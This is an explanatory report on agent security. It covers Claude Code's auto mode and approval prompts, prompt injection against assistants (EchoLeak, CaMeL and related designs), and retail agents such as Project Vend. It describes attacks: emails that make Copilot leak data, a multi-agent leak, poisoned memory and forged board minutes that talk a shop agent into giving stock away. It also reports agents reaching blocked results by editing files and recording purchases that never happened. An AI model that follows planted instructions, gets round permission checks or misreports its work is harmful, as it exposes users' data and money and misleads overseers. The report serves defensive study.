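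*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and in Anthropic's study far fewer than 48% stopped the dangerous command. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

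Even an attentive user may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Many Claude Code users had also removed most of the prompts before auto mode became the default, so for them it replaced very little human review. In June 2026, half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`.

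If reviewers tire, asking them to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found this in a simulation, and a rough example with Anthropic's figures shows how it could happen. Suppose one of 200 commands is dangerous and comes late in the session. A person who reviews all 200 has about a 5% chance of stopping it. If a filter instead selects ten commands for review, the person might still be as alert as at the start and have a 17% chance of stopping the dangerous command if it is among them. If the filter includes it 90% of the time, the overall chance is about 15%, which is three times better but still much worse than the classifier. In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten brought no improvement, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

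### Harm and output in everyday use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. An action counted if it was as serious as deleting records from a live database and the user hadn't explicitly asked for it. Such actions appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

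These percentages don't give the risk of an ordinary session, because the comparison leaves out everything the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose, for illustration, that they flag one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about six of every 100,000 manual sessions and seven of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

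Users also choose their mode, as Tesla's drivers do, and may choose manual approval for the most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an account of Anthropic's customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, sessions with manual approval will look worse because the work is riskier, regardless of the quality of the review.

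The same problem affects the claimed gain in output. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Developers who already used Claude Code heavily may have been the first to adopt auto mode, and a count of pull requests doesn't show whether the changes were useful. Some gain is plausible, because Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 pm and found three pull requests in the morning. With approval prompts, the agent would have had to wait for him at each one.

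Gusto found that roughly 10% of its session transcripts contained a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked calls, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of containing at least one block. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to see how many were dangerous.

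### Tests by outside researchers

Results from outside tests vary widely with the kind of case. In one evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, no prompt injection succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the whole collection, including attacks Anthropic had never seen.

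*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested Claude Code on deliberately vague tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the level of risk wasn't. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Counting only the actions that reached the classifier, it still missed 70% of those that went too far, and it blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

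Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task. In their tasks, whether an action is acceptable depends on how much the user has authorised, and misjudging this caused most of the classifier's mistakes in Anthropic's test. The miss rate in normal use therefore probably depends on how precisely people write their requests. Ji and colleagues' test also revealed a gap in the tiers, because more than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which run without review. When the usual command wasn't available, Claude often got the same result by editing a file.

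*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which carrying out the request in the obvious way would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with an agent that had no approval step. In a second set of tasks, auto mode blocked a necessary command in 3.9% of the harmless cases. These results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's classifier, because Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as the agent and the classifier. The agent without approval also ran in different software, which may account for part of the difference in harm rates.

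Wu and colleagues argue that people often can't tell from a command's text what it will do, as with `npm run db:push` in the Replit incident. For example, `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Their alternative first runs each command in a disposable copy of the project. A model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with this check, using the same models, reduced the harm rate from 14.8% to 10.0%. The check typically takes three to four seconds per command. It has to block network access during the trial run because restoring the earlier state can't retrieve data that has already been sent out. The harmful commands it misses should also overlap less with those missed by a text-based classifier or a person reading prompts, because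 neither of them has the report of what changed.

### Which changes people should still review

Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, although people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in a study where the classifier stopped 89%. The testers in that study were approving routine commands in an environment that didn't matter to them. An engineer who turns on manual approval for twenty minutes because a live database is at risk knows what to look for and may read every line. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Nobody has yet measured how many dangerous commands people stop under these conditions, so the advice rests on the reasonable assumption that people pay more attention when the stakes are high.

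The disadvantage of switching to Manual mode is that a person's review replaces the classifier's instead of adding to it. Users can keep the classifier for most commands by staying in auto mode and writing an "ask" rule for the few that matter most, such as those that change a live system. Claude Code then shows a prompt for those commands, and the classifier reviews the others. A developer is much more likely to read each prompt if the rule covers three commands a day instead of three hundred. For commands that should never run, a deny rule is safer than either kind of review. Nuro's engineers, for example, use one to stop Claude from deleting whole directories.

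## Assistants that read outside text: separating instructions from data

Most of the misses by Claude Code's auto mode came from misjudging what the user had authorised. An office assistant that reads email is also exposed to prompt injection by strangers, because anyone who knows an employee's address can add to the text it reads. If the injection works, the stranger can use the assistant's access without logging in.

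An assistant that answers mail needs to access private data, read text from outsiders, and send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the outside text contains the attacker's instructions, and the assistant can only follow them if it can both read the private data and send it out.

### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

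Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails and files and passing them to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak a company's data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June.

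The victim didn't have to click on anything. Once Copilot retrieved the email, instructions in it could make the model put private data into a web address, which would carry the data to the attacker's server. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

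Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the email got past two checks in Copilot, a classifier trained to spot injected instructions and a filter that removed suspicious links. Both checks had to recognise an attack by its appearance, so the attacker could keep changing that appearance until something worked.

Assistants that read outside text are vulnerable because the language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, by sending the command and the customer's text to the server separately, so that the server never treats the text as a command. Willison writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model separate instructions from data. Developers can instead design the software around the model so that the part with access to tools never reads the email.

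### Sending Bob a document

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A planner receives the user's request and can call tools, while a reader with no tools processes the outside text. The planner never receives that text or the contents of the reader's answers, and refers to the answers by name, as in "display summary 1".

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found a gap in this design and built a system called CaMeL to close it, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

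1. The planner writes a short program from the user's request alone.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable that the planner can't read.
3. The reader receives the notes with a question, such as "What is Bob's email address?", and must return an answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Any value computed from another inherits its tags.
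5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the policy for that tool. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The program might look like this in simplified form:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
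```

If the system had two models but no tags, an attacker who can edit the notes could still replace Bob's address with their own. The planner's program would run as written and send them the document. A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient be in the user's contacts, unless the user approves, and be allowed to read the attachment.

| What the notes contain | What happens |
|---|---|
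| Bob's usual address | The email goes out |
| A new address that Bob really uses | The interpreter asks the user |
| An attacker's address | The interpreter asks the user |
| An instruction to delete files | Nothing, because the program has no step that deletes files |
| The name of a confidential document | The interpreter refuses if Bob may not read it |

The interpreter can't distinguish Bob's new address from the attacker's, because both come from the notes and neither is in the contacts. It leaves that decision to the user, which brings in all the weaknesses of approval prompts. But the user has to approve only one address instead of every action, and nothing the attacker writes can make the interpreter skip the prompt.

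Tags on who may read a value combine by intersection. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rule. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An assistant that mixes many files therefore ends up with text that it can send to hardly anyone.

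### What the separation stops and what the policies cost

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and general office work, with attacks planted in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads. Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks for CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and on. The planner and reader were still separate with the policies off.

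| | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

(The attack figures cover only the runs that finished.)

Separating the two models stopped more than 99% of the attacks before any policy applied. In about two thirds of the pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the planner would not normally write for that task. If a user asks for a summary of recent payments, the planner's program contains no step that sends money, whatever the bank records contain. The policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but they nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

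The agent in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) also writes its whole plan before reading anything. Adding source tracking reduced the number of attacks it let through from four of 949 to none, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The tracking rejected about half of the plans, usually because an outside value was about to go into a sensitive tool call.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when the policies are worth their cost. Suppose one task in 100 contains an attack, and a person can do a failed task by hand for $1. At Garby and colleagues' rates, the policies would cause about 3,100 extra failures in every 10,000 tasks and prevent 0.8 successful attacks. They would pay for themselves only if a successful attack cost more than about $3,900. An attack could easily cost that much if it stole a customer list, but not if it only led to a bad restaurant recommendation.

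The estimate probably undervalues the policies. A benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who knows that an assistant takes payment details from invoices will change those details. The planner can't prevent this, because the program already includes the payment. A working product can also ask the user when a policy blocks an action, instead of abandoning the task.

CaMeL also needs more computation. In tests with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median task, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies bill for) and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an agent without defences. Part of the increase comes from planning without seeing any results. This planning is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner must prepare for windows and error messages it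 hasn't seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such work averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) avoids some of the wasted work by checking the program against the policies before running it, so a plan that would fail at its last step never starts. It can check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on values that exist only once the program is running, such as an address in a file.

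### Where the guarantee ends

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program, but the text can still influence which of the planner's existing branches runs and what the reader returns. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the supplier can control what the summary contains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this kind of manipulated output as one of three gaps. The other two are side channels, which leak information indirectly, and CaMeL's trust in the user's prompt. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the prompt, that text goes directly to the planner.

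Tracking where text came from cannot protect a user who asks the agent to follow instructions in that text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attack replaces the file's contents with another payment request. Garby and colleagues report that this was one of only two attacks to succeed in the CaMeL paper's evaluation, and that CaMeL's designers consider it outside the threats they set out to stop. The other attack planted a hotel recommendation in reviews, and the benchmark counted it as successful because the agent quoted the reviews.

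The guarantee also depends on correct tracking. Garby and colleagues found several leaks in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged, so the interpreter doesn't mark it as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A planner has little reason to write such a program for an ordinary request. But the interpreter also treated an outside value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a sentence, which ordinary programs do routinely.

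Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language whose tracking rules they proved sound in Lean. Before reading anything, their planner can declare that it will accept a particular outside value for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded, both on the task of making whatever payment a file specifies. When they removed the advance declarations, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that required acting on a file.

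Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinator correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then included it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner read an instruction hidden in that text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

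The proposed remedy passes outside values between agents through a separate channel that the next planner can't read. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent, and never with the added channel. Agents completed fewer tasks with the channel, but the drop was smaller with stronger models.

Memory creates a similar gap over time. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an account number that an attacker inserted. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent stored the number without its tag, the payment looks like one the user specified. Girrens and Wang's system stores the tag with the value and shows later planners only a description of what it saved.

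### Who writes the policies, and how often users must answer

Someone has to decide which recipients are trusted and which tools may use outside values. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who otherwise praises the design, says this makes him "deeply nervous" because he still struggles with such settings after two decades in application security.

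Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, argue that comparing only task completion is unfair to systems like CaMeL, because it credits the unprotected agent for every task it finishes, even though many products would require a person to approve its emails and payments. They ran each design on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model and counted how many approvals it needed on the tasks it completed, and how many tasks it could finish without any.

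| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Approval only when source tracking finds a violation | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides outside text from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |

(The approval figures are averages over five runs.)

By this measure, source tracking gives the agent more freedom. Its practical effect depends on what the operator would otherwise do. The agent will complete fewer tasks at a company that would have let it send emails unchecked, but a company that would have had a person approve each email will save some of that person's time.

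Their own agent, Prudentia, also tells the planner what the policies are, so the planner can look for a plan that complies. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking the user. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user answers once instead of ten times. But a user who vouches for an email without noticing an instruction buried in it also authorises that instruction. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people block harmful actions when asked for approval, but the Claude Code tester study gives good reason to doubt this.

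### Simpler designs that do less

A company that needs an assistant for only one job can avoid most of this machinery. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which three of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Two of the six are Willison's pair of models and CaMeL's generated program, and the other four are simpler.

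| Design | How it works | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Use one result to choose the next action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change its plan because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Pass on free text from the documents |
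| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | Refer back to the user's wording when it answers |

Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, a model looks at each file separately and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could write a file that tricks the model into marking it as an invoice, but a fake invoice would achieve the same thing, so the language model gives the attacker no extra advantage. This approach also doesn't require anyone to write a policy about sources.

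Map-reduce can't handle the request about Bob, because the assistant needs an address from the notes. Planning first would handle it but wouldn't detect a swapped address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this loss of flexibility unavoidable for now. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

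Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick test based on the same ingredients as Willison's trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. A team can apply the rule without building an interpreter. But a person would have to supervise the whole request about Bob, whereas CaMeL would ask only about an unfamiliar address. An agent with only two of the three can still do damage. For example, one that reads web pages and posts comments could post an attacker's advertisement without access to private data.

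*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) keeps the tracking but removes the rigid split between planner and reader. A single model writes code in a language whose compiler rejects programs that would send protected data to the wrong place. The model can read a result and then decide what to do next, as ordinary agents do. The system completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL did and blocked every attack except one trial of the hotel reviews case.

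### Do better-trained models make this unnecessary?

All these designs assume that a model may follow a malicious instruction it reads. If training makes that rare enough, an operator could do without the policies and avoid losing tasks. Recent models have made this argument much stronger. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

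Resistance varies widely between models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports 15-attempt rates on the same benchmark of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's own tests put them in the opposite order, with average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

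The most direct comparison of training with checks comes from Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against each model, hiding instructions in material that the agent read. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or captured a password. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results.

| Agent | Almost no checks | Automatic review |
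|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, these rates mean 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts, so automatic review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. For Claude, the evaluation shows very little about auto mode. If the 0.09% average covers the three Claude models that Anthropic names, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be chance. The comparison supports training far more than checks, since Claude without checks resisted a larger share of attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with them.

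Several features of the test limit that conclusion. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. Anthropic did not see the scenarios, but it may have trained its newer models against the same kinds of weakness. Nobody adjusted the attacks to the models under test, as a real attacker would have done. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, which left out the protections in both companies' browser products. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

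The ten repetitions of a scenario aren't independent either. If each of the 72 scenarios counts once, zero successes are still compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode with Opus 5, which Rehberger claims works 80% of the time. Rehberger's figure and Anthropic's zero can both be accurate, because he was looking for a single method that works, while Trajectory Labs measured how often a prepared set of attacks succeeded.

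Low rates also add up when attempts are cheap. If each attempt has an independent 0.09% chance of success, someone who sends 1,000 emails has a 59% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not fully independent. In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would produce at least one success 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20%. Attacks seem to fail every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so an attacker gains less from repeating an attack than independence would imply, and more from finding a weak situation.

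Training is therefore most useful for assistants whose mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. If an assistant only shows its user a summary of the news, a well-trained model may be enough protection, because a rare false sentence does limited harm and source tracking would hide or block much of what the user wants to read. An assistant that can email a customer database to any address needs stronger protection, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. A policy that requires the user's approval before such files go to anyone but known contacts would hold even if the model followed every malicious instruction it read.

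The two approaches also work well together. When the planner writes better programs, fewer tasks fail because of the restrictions, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found with stronger models. A reader that resists injection is less likely to return the attacker's address, so the user has to approve or reject fewer forged addresses.

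## Selling and customer service: business rules in the prompt or in code

An assistant can cost a company money without an attacker or a tool call, because the company may have to honour what the assistant tells a customer.

### A promise about a bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the reply, someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week. In February an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

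Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information from its chatbot, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

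Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular. A scripted chatbot with one outdated sentence could have created the same liability.

The chatbot issued no refund and changed no booking, so a check on tool calls would have had nothing to stop. The consequential action was its answer, which Moffatt relied on when buying the tickets. Staff later applied the written policy correctly and refused the refund, but only after the purchase.

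Software can easily check a $480 refund against a limit, but noticing that "have already travelled" contradicts a policy page requires some understanding of language. A second model can make that comparison, but it can miss some contradictions. For topics where mistakes are most expensive, a company can instead have software recognise the question and display the relevant policy paragraph word for word. This prevents misstatements on those topics if the software recognises the question and the paragraph is up to date, but a customer with an unusual case may get an unhelpful answer.

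### Claude's office shop

The best-documented test of an AI agent in retail took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge, some baskets of snacks and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices in the checkout system and answered customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them tried to get it to misbehave.

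The agent refused orders for sensitive items and found suppliers for unusual requests, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

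Customers also talked the agent into giving them numerous discount codes and a few free items, including a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The announcement was only text, and no software enforced it in later conversations.

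### Procedures or a newer model?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with better results. The agent became reliable at finding goods, pricing them at a profit and completing sales, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Its operators had made several additions:

| Addition | How it worked | Purpose or reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost shown for each item | The inventory tool displayed it, and the agent still chose the price | To make sales at a loss less likely |
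| Payment links | The agent could collect the money before ordering | To reduce the risk of unpaid orders |
| Research before every quote | An instruction told the agent to check price and delivery time with its tools | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| An AI "CEO" | A second Claude agent set targets and ruled on financial requests | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items |

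Anthropic says the research procedure was one of its most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that help human employees avoid common mistakes. The company describes "forcing" the agent to follow procedures, but it did this through the prompt. The result is therefore evidence that a well-chosen rule in a prompt can work. This rule gave the agent a specific task at a specific time, which is easier to follow than a general instruction to be profitable.

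The CEO was much less useful than the 80% figure suggests. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of the CEO. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so the CEO was a weak check on the other agent.

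These results can't separate the effect of the procedures from that of the model. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, rewrote the instructions, added the tools and opened shops in two more cities, in overlapping stages. The customers also changed, as employees grew tired of haggling. To measure the effect of the procedures alone, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new procedures, or the new model without them, with equally determined customers. The reports do suggest that some faults depended on missing information, since even a capable model has no basis for pricing a cube if it can't see what the cube cost.

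### Forged board papers

Anthropic also let outsiders test both versions. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in which nearly 70 journalists had access to the agent. The first version, with Sonnet 3.7, at first refused to order a PlayStation "under any conditions". After more than 140 messages from one reporter, it announced that everything would be free for two hours. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and the agent set all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, which it gave away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red. A reporter had to approve purchases in this version, so a person presumably approved the PlayStation too.

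The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, had the AI CEO, and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. It refused discounts for a while. Then a reporter posted forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the CEO's authority and all for-profit sales. The agent told the CEO that this looked like fraud, and the CEO demanded confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, the CEO accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

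Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as the conversation history filled its memory. Anthropic also noted that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones its ordinary users get. But in both versions the agent could set a price of zero, so only the model's resistance to persuasion protected the stock. Checkout software that refused any price below cost would have protected it even if the agent believed a forged document. Similarly, the $80 limit, if software enforced it, would block the purchase of a PlayStation however good the argument for one, though it would not stop a series of small, foolish orders.

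A price floor can also block sensible sales. It makes sense for a shopkeeper to sell sandwiches below cost an hour before they expire, but under a price floor the shop would have to throw them away unless someone had written an exception.

Later agents seem harder to fool. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says he doesn't think humans could run the Anthropic machine much better. He gives no figures, and his company's business is AI-run shops. About 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. However, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the event.

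Ordinary software could prevent the false records by marking an item as bought only when the supplier's confirmation arrives. The mistakes at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm would be harder to prevent with a rule written in advance. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that its agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A spending limit would probably have let the eggs through. Any barista could have stopped the order, but the baristas saw the eggs only after delivery.

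At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs employs them itself and guarantees their pay, so the agent's mistakes can't cost them their wages.

### Salesforce moves rules out of the prompt

Salesforce's Agentforce product lets companies build agents for sales and customer service. The Information reported that Salesforce executives had begun telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. One executive said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. The company also struggled with "drift", in which an agent strays from its task when users ask distracting questions. Longport, relaying the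 same report, adds that a model given more than eight instructions begins to omit some.

A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was retreating from language models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI division, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that models follow processes less consistently as the processes become more complex, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". An agent that followed each of eight steps correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would complete the whole process correctly only 43% of the time.

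Most of the failures Salesforce describes come from its own agents. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* reports that the company's first agents didn't always behave as intended, even with detailed prompts. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes an agent that quizzed salespeople on new products but focused on minor technical details that were useless for selling. It also describes the company's service agent, which had broad instructions to be helpful and started recommending competitors' software to Salesforce customers.

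Salesforce responded to the second failure by banning any mention of another company's product. The agent then could not help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. So the company replaced the ban with a looser instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Salesforce found that this case called for judgment rather than a fixed rule, because whether a competitor's name belongs in the answer depends on the customer's question.

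By contrast, Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) assigns understanding what a customer wants to the model and carrying out critical actions to fixed logic. The tool for this, Agent Script, has been generally available since February 2026 and lets a developer write ordinary code and instructions for the model in the same file.

Salesforce gives the example of a bank transfer. The model talks to the customer and collects the two account numbers and the amount. Code then checks that all three are present, that the amount is under the transfer limit and that the account holds enough money. The transfer tool appears in the model's list of tools only after every check has passed. Until then, a customer can't get the transfer made by arguing with the model, because it has no transfer tool to call. Once the tool is available, code fills in the accounts and the amount from the values it has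 checked.

The model still interprets ambiguous requests, explains refusals and adapts its tone. Salesforce recommends leaving more to the model in open-ended support, for low-stakes questions and in new products whose procedures are still changing, and warns that too rigid a boundary produces an agent that is expensive to maintain and can't handle real conversations.

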